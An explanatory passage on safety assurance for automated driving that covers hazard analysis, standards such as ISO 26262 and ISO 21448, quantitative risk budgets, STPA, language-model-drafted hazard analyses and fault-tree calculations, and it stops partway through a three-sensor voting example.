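# Hazard analysis, simulation and stochastic fault trees in automated driving, and their limits for neural networks

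## What must be shown before a car may drive itself?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without human supervision. Before a manufacturer releases one, it must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it bases much of that argument on three established methods. Hazard analysis and risk assessment is a procedure for listing the vehicle behaviours that could hurt someone and rating how dangerous each is. A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event, such as a failure to brake, to the component failures behind it, so that engineers can calculate the event's probability from the probabilities of its causes. Simulation runs the driving system through many virtual traffic situations to estimate how often it would crash.

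Engineers developed these methods for machines whose parts they had designed and could explain. Only some parts of an automated car fit that description. The car processes camera images with neural networks, which learn statistical relations between inputs and outputs from training examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. How much can the three methods still establish about such a car? Some safety researchers think a safety argument needs a causal explanation of how the system fails, while others think a carefully measured failure rate can be enough.

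### From sensors to steering

Self-driving cars usually use a pipeline of sensing, perception, planning and control. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) treats this as the standard design for cars that drive without supervision. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of detected objects or an image in which every pixel has a label like "road" or "person". Planning uses that description to choose a path and a speed, and control converts them into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

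Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb. If the perception stage puts the pedestrian on the object list at roughly the right distance, the planner lowers the target speed and the controller applies the brakes. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner does not lower the speed for them, and the car will hit them even if planning and control work exactly as designed.

Automated cars use neural networks mostly for perception, though Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, also report machine learning in planning. A part that uses machine learning is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. In end-to-end designs, a single network performs most or all of the steps from sensor data to the planned path or the steering command.

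### Who takes over

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere). ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles of human and machine, not by how advanced the technology is. The most important role for safety is the fallback, which is to respond when something breaks or when the car leaves its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed the system).

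At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver keeps watching the road and corrects the car when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under the conditions it was designed for. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over on request. If a radar sensor fails, a Level 3 system asks the user to take over and keeps driving, more slowly, for several seconds. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over. A Level 4 taxi with a comparable failure switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance. In the taxonomy, such a stable stop is a minimal risk condition. A car that can reach this condition only when the shoulder is free is still Level 3.

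The move from Level 2 to Level 3 upsets the older way of arguing for safety. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains why, drawing on BMW's approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper illustrates the older argument with a lane-keeping assistant. A violent steering movement would throw the car out of its lane even with the driver's hands on the wheel, so engineers cap the steering force with a simple mechanism that needs no cameras. The car can still drift gently, but an attentive driver will usually correct that. The maker can therefore tolerate about one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, a rate that test drives can confirm.

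Without an attentive driver, a gentle drift can end in a collision, and the cap on steering force does not prevent this. Safety then depends on the components that detect a dangerous situation and react to it. The Level 3 user is only a partial substitute for an attentive driver, because they need a request and some seconds of warning before taking over. If perception misses a pedestrian and no other part of the system detects the error, the system sends no request.

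### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers describe how systems go wrong as a causal chain from fault to error to failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

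A fault, such as a programmer's mistake in the code that converts radar readings to distances, can lie dormant for years. Then an unusual reading activates it, and the system stores a distance of 80 metres to the car in front when the true distance is 8. That wrong value is an error. If the planner relies on it and the car does not brake, the vehicle has failed. Many errors don't lead to failures because a second sensor provides a conflicting reading in time. Redundant designs are meant to stop errors in this way.

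The same failure can have very different kinds of causes. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for no reason. A bit may have flipped in a memory chip. This is a random hardware failure, and engineers can't predict when one will happen, but they know fairly well how often such failures occur. Or the software may have tried to use an invalid memory address. This is a systematic design fault, which is present in every copy of the program and can recur whenever the same conditions do, until someone corrects it.

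A neural network may classify a shadow on the asphalt as an obstacle even though nothing has broken, and there may be no line of code to correct. Safety engineers call such a weakness a functional insufficiency, a limit of performance or specification that can cause harm although every part works as built. The shadow is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the limit into hazardous behaviour. Low sun, or a parked van that hides half a pedestrian, can also be a triggering condition.

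Better engineering makes insufficiencies rarer but does not eliminate them. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them with an error of at most one metre along the road. They write that no current perception system meets this requirement every time, and that intensive testing will always find violations.

It is debatable whether the classical chain covers such cases. The definition of a fault is broad, and Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows an inadequate specification. But if a network overlooks one pedestrian in ten thousand, an investigator could blame its weights, a gap in the training images or the choice of network, and would often have no way to decide between them.

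### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, meaning hardware failures and design faults. It defines the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, ratings from A to D that set how rigorous development must be. Engineers applying it start from a specification they presume to be safe. Werling and colleagues point out that if nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction, so the analysis misses it. They see a worse obstacle in the requirement that developers resolve every error they identify, because no perception system can meet it. The third edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* was still a working draft in March 2026.

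ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functional insufficiencies. It applies to automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and includes misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. It excludes cybersecurity threats, deliberate abuse and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. As Patel and colleagues describe the method, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the risk from the hazardous ones, including those that nobody has yet thought of. Werling and colleagues object to keeping the standard separate from ISO 26262, because a Level 3 car needs the same components to be free of faults and to perform well, and two parallel frameworks duplicate work and may leave gaps in responsibility.

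ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), covers AI components inside the vehicle, mainly those based on machine learning. It addresses insufficient outputs as well as systematic and random hardware errors, and describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of safety. It does not discuss particular techniques, such as deep neural networks, in detail, and it gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI.

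UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the standard's extension to lorries. The standard specifies topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing and data integrity. It sets no pass/fail criteria and, according to UL, no acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to choose that level.

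It is hard to turn such a number into a requirement on a neural network. Werling and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that, for Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle down into targets for its components but is vague about how, while ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the breakdown has already been done. A month later, ISO published ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, which gives guidance on design, verification and validation for Levels 3 and 4. It is a technical specification, a step below a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision, along with ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

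Binding international rules are close but not yet in force. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted identical requirements under two treaties, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reported. Parties to the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which brings in the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the 1958 agreement's regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and they will have to monitor the driving system after release. The driving system must also drive at least as well as a competent human,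 according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### How much risk is acceptable

The ISO standards and the UN rules both describe the goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk". The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) extends this goal to every hazard, whether it comes from failures or from insufficiencies. The phrase implies that some risk will remain but doesn't specify how much is reasonable.

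A common way to settle the amount is a positive risk balance, which requires that switching the system on reduces risk on average. Werling and colleagues express it as an inequality for each level of injury:

*k* · λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the average number of injury events per hour of driving, and *k* is a safety factor greater than one. The accident statistics for human drivers are invented but convenient figures for the kind of driving in question: 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours.

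| Injury level | Events in 10⁹ hours | Rate per hour | Average hours between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight or worse | 900 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 million |
| Severe or fatal | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 million |
| Fatal | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million |

With a safety factor of 2, the system may cause at most 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, or about one every 13 million hours.

A system could satisfy the criterion while being worse than people in some situations, provided it is sufficiently better in others. Werling and colleagues count only crashes that the system causes, not those that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The baseline depends on the operational design domain, so a maker who restricts the car to easier roads, where people seldom crash, may have to meet a stricter target. Accident statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers, so the average driver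 they reflect is an easier standard to beat than the competent driver of the UN rules.

A test fleet would have to drive about 20 million hours without causing a single severe injury to show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate of such injuries is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred cars driving day and night would need almost 23 years, and a substantial change to the software would make it doubtful that the earlier hours still applied. Large commercial fleets collect hours much faster, but only after the system has been released.

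Werling and colleagues call this the approval trap. To escape it, they propose that engineers measure each part of the car separately and use their knowledge of how the parts fit together to calculate what the whole will do, instead of treating the car as a black box. In their example, three different sensors vote on whether a pedestrian is present, and 1,000 test encounters support an estimate that would take about 100,000 if testers looked only at whether the car stopped. This reduction assumes that camera, lidar and radar miss pedestrians independently of one another.

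## How does hazard analysis find and rank dangers?

A limit on injuries per hour applies to everything the car does, so engineers need to identify the specific dangers before they can act on it. ISO 26262 prescribes hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for this purpose. Engineers do this analysis before they settle the design, and a danger they leave out of it may never get a safety requirement.

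### From a malfunction to a safety goal

HARA starts with an item definition, which describes the function under analysis, its operating states and its boundaries. For an automated car, the item could be everything the car needs to drive in city traffic at up to 50 km/h. The team then asks how the vehicle could misbehave, often using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a moderator guides the team in applying words such as "no" and "late" to each function. For braking, these guidewords give "no braking" and "late braking".

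A malfunction is dangerous only in some situations. If the brakes do not respond in an empty car park, probably nobody gets hurt, but if a pedestrian is ahead, somebody may die. The team therefore pairs each malfunctioning behaviour with driving situations and rates each pair, called a hazardous event, for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how common the situation is) and controllability (whether the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm).

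| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | 90 to 99% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Monthly, or 1 to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
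| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | (no such class) |

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ISO 26262 sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum means QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality processes are enough.

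One hazardous event is a car failing to brake for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. At city speeds the collision could be fatal, so the severity is S3. Pedestrians walk close to traffic on almost every city drive, so the exposure is E4. If an attentive driver is supervising, the team rates controllability as C2, because most drivers would see the pedestrian and brake, but some would react too late. The three ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

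The event rises to ASIL D if the car has no driver, even with the same street, pedestrian and camera. The pedestrian might still jump aside, but a safety argument can hardly count on that, so controllability becomes C3.

The team then writes a safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle that does not specify the technical solution, such as "The car shall avoid a collision with a pedestrian in its path (ASIL D)". Needless hard braking is also a hazard and gets its own goal. Engineers merge similar goals and give the merged goal the highest ASIL among them, as *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) explains.

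HARA rates what the car does, so the rating is the same whether the camera broke or a neural network overlooked the pedestrian. Of these two causes, ISO 26262 strictly covers only the broken camera. Werling and colleagues deliberately rate hazardous behaviour regardless of cause, because they cannot rule out any kind of cause in advance for most hazardous behaviours of a Level 3 system.

### Too many situations

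A HARA takes fairly little effort for an ordinary vehicle function. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, rates the effort as lower than for most other risk analyses and notes that the result is often just a table. But for automated driving, Khatun, Wagner and colleagues describe the effort as very high in *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, because there are so many scenarios to assess.

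In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier German project that followed ISO 26262 closely. Its unmanned vehicle only had to protect roadworks on the hard shoulder. The engineers identified 37 malfunctions and 108 scenes, and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios from them. Automatic filtering left 750 for experts to read one by one.

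Many of these scenarios differed only in their cause. A car may drift into the oncoming lane because it misjudged the lane markings, misjudged its own position on the map, or had a broken steering actuator, but the event is the same for an oncoming driver. Graubohm and colleagues therefore start from the car's visible motion and ask how it could deviate from what the situation requires. All 37 malfunctions fit into six deviations: the car fails to accelerate, brake or change course when it should, or does one of these things when it should not.

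In one example, a pedestrian walks out from behind an obstruction on the far side of a two-lane street and stops at the centre line. The car should slow down and pass as far from the centre line as it can. The analysis found that the car could endanger the pedestrian by keeping its speed, accelerating or turning towards them, and could endanger its passengers by braking suddenly or swerving into something at the roadside.

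A HARA that starts from malfunctions records which function lies behind each hazard, but engineers who take this shortcut and start from motion have to reconstruct that link later. They also still have a large number of driving situations to consider. Werling and colleagues reduce this number by leaving out, at this stage, any circumstance that makes the misbehaviour more likely without making its consequences worse. Their example is rain, which can degrade perception and braking but is not needed to judge what happens when the car fails to brake.

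### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback about the process's state. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) apply STPA to an aircraft flown by a neural network. They explain that a controller may also contain a process model, which is its internal picture of the process it controls. For a human controller, this is a mental model.

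In the pedestrian example, the driving system is the controller and the moving car is the process. The braking command is a control action, the sensor data are feedback, and the list of detected objects is part of the process model.

The analysis has four steps. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, here death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car that comes too close to a pedestrian. It draws the control loops. It then goes through every control action and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways:

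| Way of being unsafe | The braking command |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The system sends no braking command although a pedestrian is in the path |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The system brakes abruptly on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The system brakes too late to stop before the pedestrian |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The system releases the brakes before the pedestrian has left the lane |

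*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists missing, abrupt and late braking commands for an automated driving system, and marks duration as not applicable. Duration matters for physical safety, however, because a car that stops braking at 20 km/h can still hit someone. The analysis also covers the human's commands. A driver may fail to ask for control after the car has left its operational design domain, or the system may not respond when asked.

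In the last step, the team looks for loss scenarios, which are circumstances that could cause an unsafe control action or stop a correct one from taking effect. In one scenario, the braking command is missing because the network fails to detect the pedestrian, even though no component has broken. In another, the system sends the command but the brakes do not carry it out. The team can derive a requirement from each scenario, for example that the car must slow down when a parked van hides the kerb.

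STPA can thus describe the missed pedestrian without classifying it as a malfunction. It doesn't measure how serious or likely the event is, so VDA recommends adding another method for a numerical ranking. The lists STPA produces also grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and, with four types of loss scenario for each, 320 loss scenarios.

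### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, keeps HARA's general pattern and adds a search for circumstances that expose weaknesses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the sequence. Engineers identify hazards in the function as specified, assess the risk and set criteria for how much may remain. Then they look for insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function. After release, they monitor the cars on the road.

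Patel and colleagues describe how a triggering condition and an operational situation combine to make a test scenario. For example, the triggering condition could be low sun, and the situation could be a car approaching a crossing at 40 km/h while someone steps out. Engineers can stage the scenario on a test track or in a simulator, and the car passes or fails based on how it behaves.

The standard's sorting of scenarios produces four areas, which Khatun and colleagues number as follows:

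| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

If the network fails to detect pedestrians in dark coats when the sun is low, and nobody has noticed, the scenario lies in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 when a test drive reveals the weakness, and then to Area 1 if retraining the network or adding a second sensor solves the problem. Khatun and colleagues consider Area 3 the most critical.

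One suggested method is to start from known hazardous scenarios and vary their parameters in simulation. An engineer could change the height of the sun, the colour of a pedestrian's coat and the pedestrian's walking speed until new failures appear. This works well for scenarios close to those people have already thought of. But the simulation cannot produce, say, a pedestrian carrying a large mirror if it has no parameter for one.

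The acceptance criterion determines how small the hazardous areas have to become. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO 21448 allows qualitative or quantitative thresholds, based on principles such as a risk no greater than that of a competent human driver. VDA objects that the standard contains no quantitative risk analysis and no systematic way to prioritise the risks it finds. These descriptions are compatible, because a manufacturer may adopt a numerical target under the standard but need a method from elsewhere to calculate whether the car meets it.

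### Calculating what a budget permits

Werling and colleagues supply such a method. For dangers that arise in short episodes, they multiply four factors:

λ(injury) = λ(scenario) × *p*(behaviour) × *p*(collision) × *p*(injury)

The first factor is how many times per hour the car meets the scenario. The others are the probabilities that the car then behaves hazardously, that this leads to a collision, and that the collision causes an injury of the given level.

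In their worked example, a car has stopped halfway across a lane line in a traffic jam. The vehicle in front steers around it, and the automated car has to react. The numbers are illustrative:

- The scenario occurs once in 50 hours, or 2 × 10⁻² times per hour.
- Without a reaction, a collision is certain, so *p*(collision) = 1.
- One such collision in ten is fatal, so *p*(injury) = 0.1.

If the car never reacted, it would cause 2 × 10⁻³ fatal injuries per hour, or one every 500 hours. The engineers allow this scenario 1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tenth of the rate of fatal injuries they assume for human drivers in all scenarios together. The permitted probability of failing to react follows by division:

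*p*(behaviour) = 10⁻⁹ / (2 × 10⁻² × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car may fail in one of two million encounters. Testers would need about two million encounters without a failure to support that figure directly. At one encounter per 50 hours, that would take 100 million hours of driving, so the design relies on redundant sensors.

The HARA ratings are coarse versions of factors in the formula. Exposure corresponds to the scenario rate, controllability to the collision probability, and severity to the injury probability. Neighbouring classes of exposure and controllability differ by roughly a factor of ten, so the class numbers behave like exponents, and adding them corresponds to multiplying the quantities. The ASIL then reflects how unlikely the remaining factor, the hazardous behaviour, has to be.

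But the correspondence is loose. The blocked lane is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B, the second-lowest level. The calculated limit is about one hazardous failure in 100 million hours (2 × 10⁻² × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸ per hour). In IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, that rate is on the edge of the band for the strictest level. An engineer could not tell from the ASIL alone that detection had to be so reliable.

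Some dangers last a long time instead of arising in a single episode. A car following a lorry, for instance, could wrongly accelerate at any moment. For these dangers, the calculation uses the share of driving time spent in the situation and the hourly rate of the misbehaviour. Suppose a car spends a fifth of its time behind lorries, half of all wrongful accelerations end in a collision, and one collision in a hundred is fatal. A budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour then permits 10⁻⁹ / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁶ wrongful accelerations per hour spent behind a lorry.

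Sometimes the calculation shows that no safety measure is necessary. Werling and colleagues consider a tree that falls between the automated car and the vehicle ahead. They found one reported incident on German motorways in ten years, rounded this up to one in five years, and estimated that a car in a traffic jam would encounter this scenario 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts and one collision in ten causes severe injuries, the risk is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which they accept. In other cases, the permitted failure rate may be lower than the planned sensors can realistically achieve. They give the example of a system that changes lanes by itself, where it is sensible to drop the function.

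Multiplying averages can give the wrong risk when one circumstance affects several factors. Suppose a car meets half its pedestrians in daylight and half in the dark. It misses one in a million by day and nine in a million at night, and the chance that a miss is fatal is 0.1 by day and 0.3 at night. The average miss rate is five in a million and the average chance of death is 0.2, which suggests one death per million encounters. Calculating day and night separately gives 1.4 deaths per million. In such cases, Werling and colleagues recommend using cautious estimates or dividing the situation into narrower scenarios. Where many circumstances interact, they estimate the risk by sampling from a simulation.

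### Limits on outcomes instead of ratings

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that a list of driving situations is the wrong starting point for an automated car, both because the list would be practically endless and because the car partly chooses which situations it gets into.

Suppose a fault limits the brakes to a deceleration of 4 m/s². This is a hazard for a human driver who expects full braking, and in a HARA, analysts would estimate how often drivers need to brake harder than that. An automated car that has detected the fault can slow down and leave more space. If its developers have also programmed it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will very rarely need more than 4 m/s². Exposure then depends on the design, so an analysis that takes it as given risks being circular. A fixed exposure rating also doesn't reflect how much conditions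 vary. Snow depends on the season, and pedestrians run across some streets far more often than others.

The quantitative risk norm therefore begins with outcomes. Developers define classes of consequence, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and set a maximum frequency for each. They can add classes for events without injury, such as a near miss that frightens someone. Next they divide all conceivable incidents into types, so that every incident belongs to exactly one type. For each class of consequence *j*, the contributions of all incident types *k* must stay within the limit:

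Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*) < *f*(acceptable, *j*)

Warg and colleagues sketch three types of incident involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. In the first, the car passes within a metre of the person at more than 10 km/h without touching them. The second is a collision at less than 10 km/h, and the third is a collision at between 10 and 70 km/h, which can be fatal. In their made-up figures, 70 per cent of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30 per cent cause moderate ones.

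Suppose the norm allows 4 × 10⁻⁷ moderate injuries per hour and faster collisions account for 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. That leaves 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for slow collisions. Since 30 per cent of slow collisions cause moderate injuries, their total frequency must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.3 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The resulting safety goal is to have fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour with vulnerable road users at speeds below 10 km/h.

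The set of goals is complete by construction, because no incident can fall outside the classification. Engineers still have to analyse scenarios to show that the design meets the goals, as Warg and colleagues acknowledge, but an overlooked scenario no longer means a missing goal. The goals cover the pedestrian with the mirror from the start, even if nobody has thought about how to detect the mirror.

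The limits apply to every cause, whether a broken chip, a programming mistake or a weak sensor, so ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 would no longer need separate hazard analyses. Probably no one can check such a budget in full. Werling and colleagues point out that there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. They calculate probabilities for performance limits and random hardware failures, but rely on rigorous development processes to keep programming mistakes rare. Warg and colleagues would also accept such processes as evidence, so part of their budget would rest on judgement.

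Warg and colleagues expect controversy over a document that states how many people a car may kill per hour of operation, but they reply that existing standards contain the same decision in a less visible form. An explicit budget also exposes choices about who bears the risk. If children were harder to detect than adults, most of the permitted deaths could be children's even though the total looked acceptable. Warg and colleagues doubt that anyone would accept that distribution of deaths.

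### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

Much of this work is filling in long tables, so several groups have tried giving it to large language models. In an early case study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT for STPA of an automatic emergency brake and other systems. They found that ChatGPT was unreliable without human intervention, but could outperform human experts when the work was carefully divided between it and people.

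Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control diagram, losses and hazards of an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

The second result is less impressive than it looks. The prompt also contained hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned those hazards. The annotators accepted all 22 as useful, including one about a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. The brake example also comes from the standard STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training.

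The share of good suggestions also does not measure how many dangers the model overlooked. Counting those requires a complete reference list. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), which tests automated STPA for precision and completeness, notes that the literature contains no structured dataset of STPA results.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reference set of 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects, all concerning a car that produces drive force when it should not. Certified engineers wrote the analyses. Two reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The paper also tests how well nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, can reproduce the experts' work from a description of each situation.

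The models nearly always named the right people at risk, but they did badly at the ratings. Wu and colleagues scored the ratings with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The best scores were 0.261 for the ASIL and 0.216 for controllability. A simple set of hand-written rules beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on the ASIL, with a score of 0.171, and 13 of them on controllability.

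Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but cannot yet classify risk reliably. Even the claim about descriptions is generous, because no model scored above 0.2 out of 1 for capturing the causal chain of the particular situation. In one case, the experts described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and gave no distance, although slope and distance both affect whether a driver can prevent the crash.

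In another case, a car slowing down from 40 km/h at a junction suddenly produces drive force while a vulnerable road user crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated the event S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and, because the driver had room to react, C1 for controllability, which gives ASIL B. The model's ratings matched on severity and exposure, but its controllability rating was C3, and this single difference raised the result to ASIL D.

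That mistake costs money, but rating a hazard too low can remove a safety requirement altogether. When the models answered directly, they put 14.9 per cent of the cases that experts had rated ASIL A, B or C into QM. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, and the test covers only one type of malfunction, so these figures may not hold for current models. A year earlier, Raeisdanaei and colleagues had trusted language models to suggest what could go wrong but were sceptical of the models' judgements of severity and controllability.

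A tool that drafts safety analyses can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, results silently attributed to the wrong version of the model, and a report issued with unresolved validation errors.

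## How does a fault tree turn component failures into a system failure probability?

A hazard analysis can end with a numerical limit, such as at most one failure to react per two million encounters with a blocked lane. Engineers then use fault trees to find out whether a planned set of sensors, computers and brakes can meet that limit, preferably before they build the car.

In a description of how it used fault trees in aircraft design, Boeing credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with inventing the technique in 1962. Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman nuclear missile. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA abandoned numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986 because an estimate from early in the Apollo programme gave astronauts a poor chance of reaching the Moon and returning.

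### Gates and cut sets

The analysis starts from the top event, the unwanted event whose probability the engineers want to know. For an automated car, it could be "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". The engineers ask what could directly cause this event, then what could cause each of those causes. They stop at basic events, which are usually failures of single components.

Gates connect the levels of the tree. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014), a survey of more than 150 papers, defines three standard gates. The formulas below hold if the inputs fail independently, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ.

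| Gate | The output event occurs if | Probability of the output event |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all inputs occur | *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ |
| OR | at least one input occurs | 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ) |
| Voting, *k* out of *n* | at least *k* of the *n* inputs occur | the sum over all combinations with *k* or more failures |

Suppose an AND gate has three inputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Its output event has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012. If an OR gate combines this event with another whose probability is 0.1, its output event has a probability of 1 − 0.988 × 0.9 = 0.1108.

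A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. For example, a car might brake for a pedestrian only when at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the pedestrian. Misses by any two sensors then form a minimal cut set, so there are three. Misses by all three sensors are also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because two misses are enough. If the tree includes complete brake failure, that event is a minimal cut set on its own. Engineers look for such single points of failure first, and can find them without any probabilities.

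When failures are rare, the sum of the minimal cut sets' probabilities is close to the system failure probability. It is slightly too high because it counts overlapping cases more than once. The error becomes large when failures are frequent. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each add up to 1, but the true probability is 0.65.

The gate formulas also go wrong if the same basic event appears in several places. Imagine two computers that back each other up. Each breaks down by itself with probability 0.01, and both depend on a power supply that fails with probability 0.001. Someone who treats the two as independent would calculate that each is out of action with probability 0.011 and both with probability 0.00012. But the power supply alone disables both with probability 0.001. The correct calculation considers the two states of the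 supply separately:

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.01² = 0.0011

That is nine times as high as the careless result. Programs can repeat this split for each event in turn, but only for shared causes that someone has included in the tree. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that finding the others takes expert judgement.

### A vote among three sensors

Werling and colleagues use this three-sensor detector to show how redundancy reduces the testing needed. In their 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians, respectively.

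Dividing misses by encounters would give the best sensor a failure probability of zero, which is hard to believe after only 1,000 trials. Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate instead. They start by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, update this assumption with the test results, and take the average of what remains plausible:

*p* = (misses + 1) / (trials + 2)

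The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, or roughly 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. (A later example in the same paper repeats the calculation for another scenario and prints the results ten times too small, as 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴.)

The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian:

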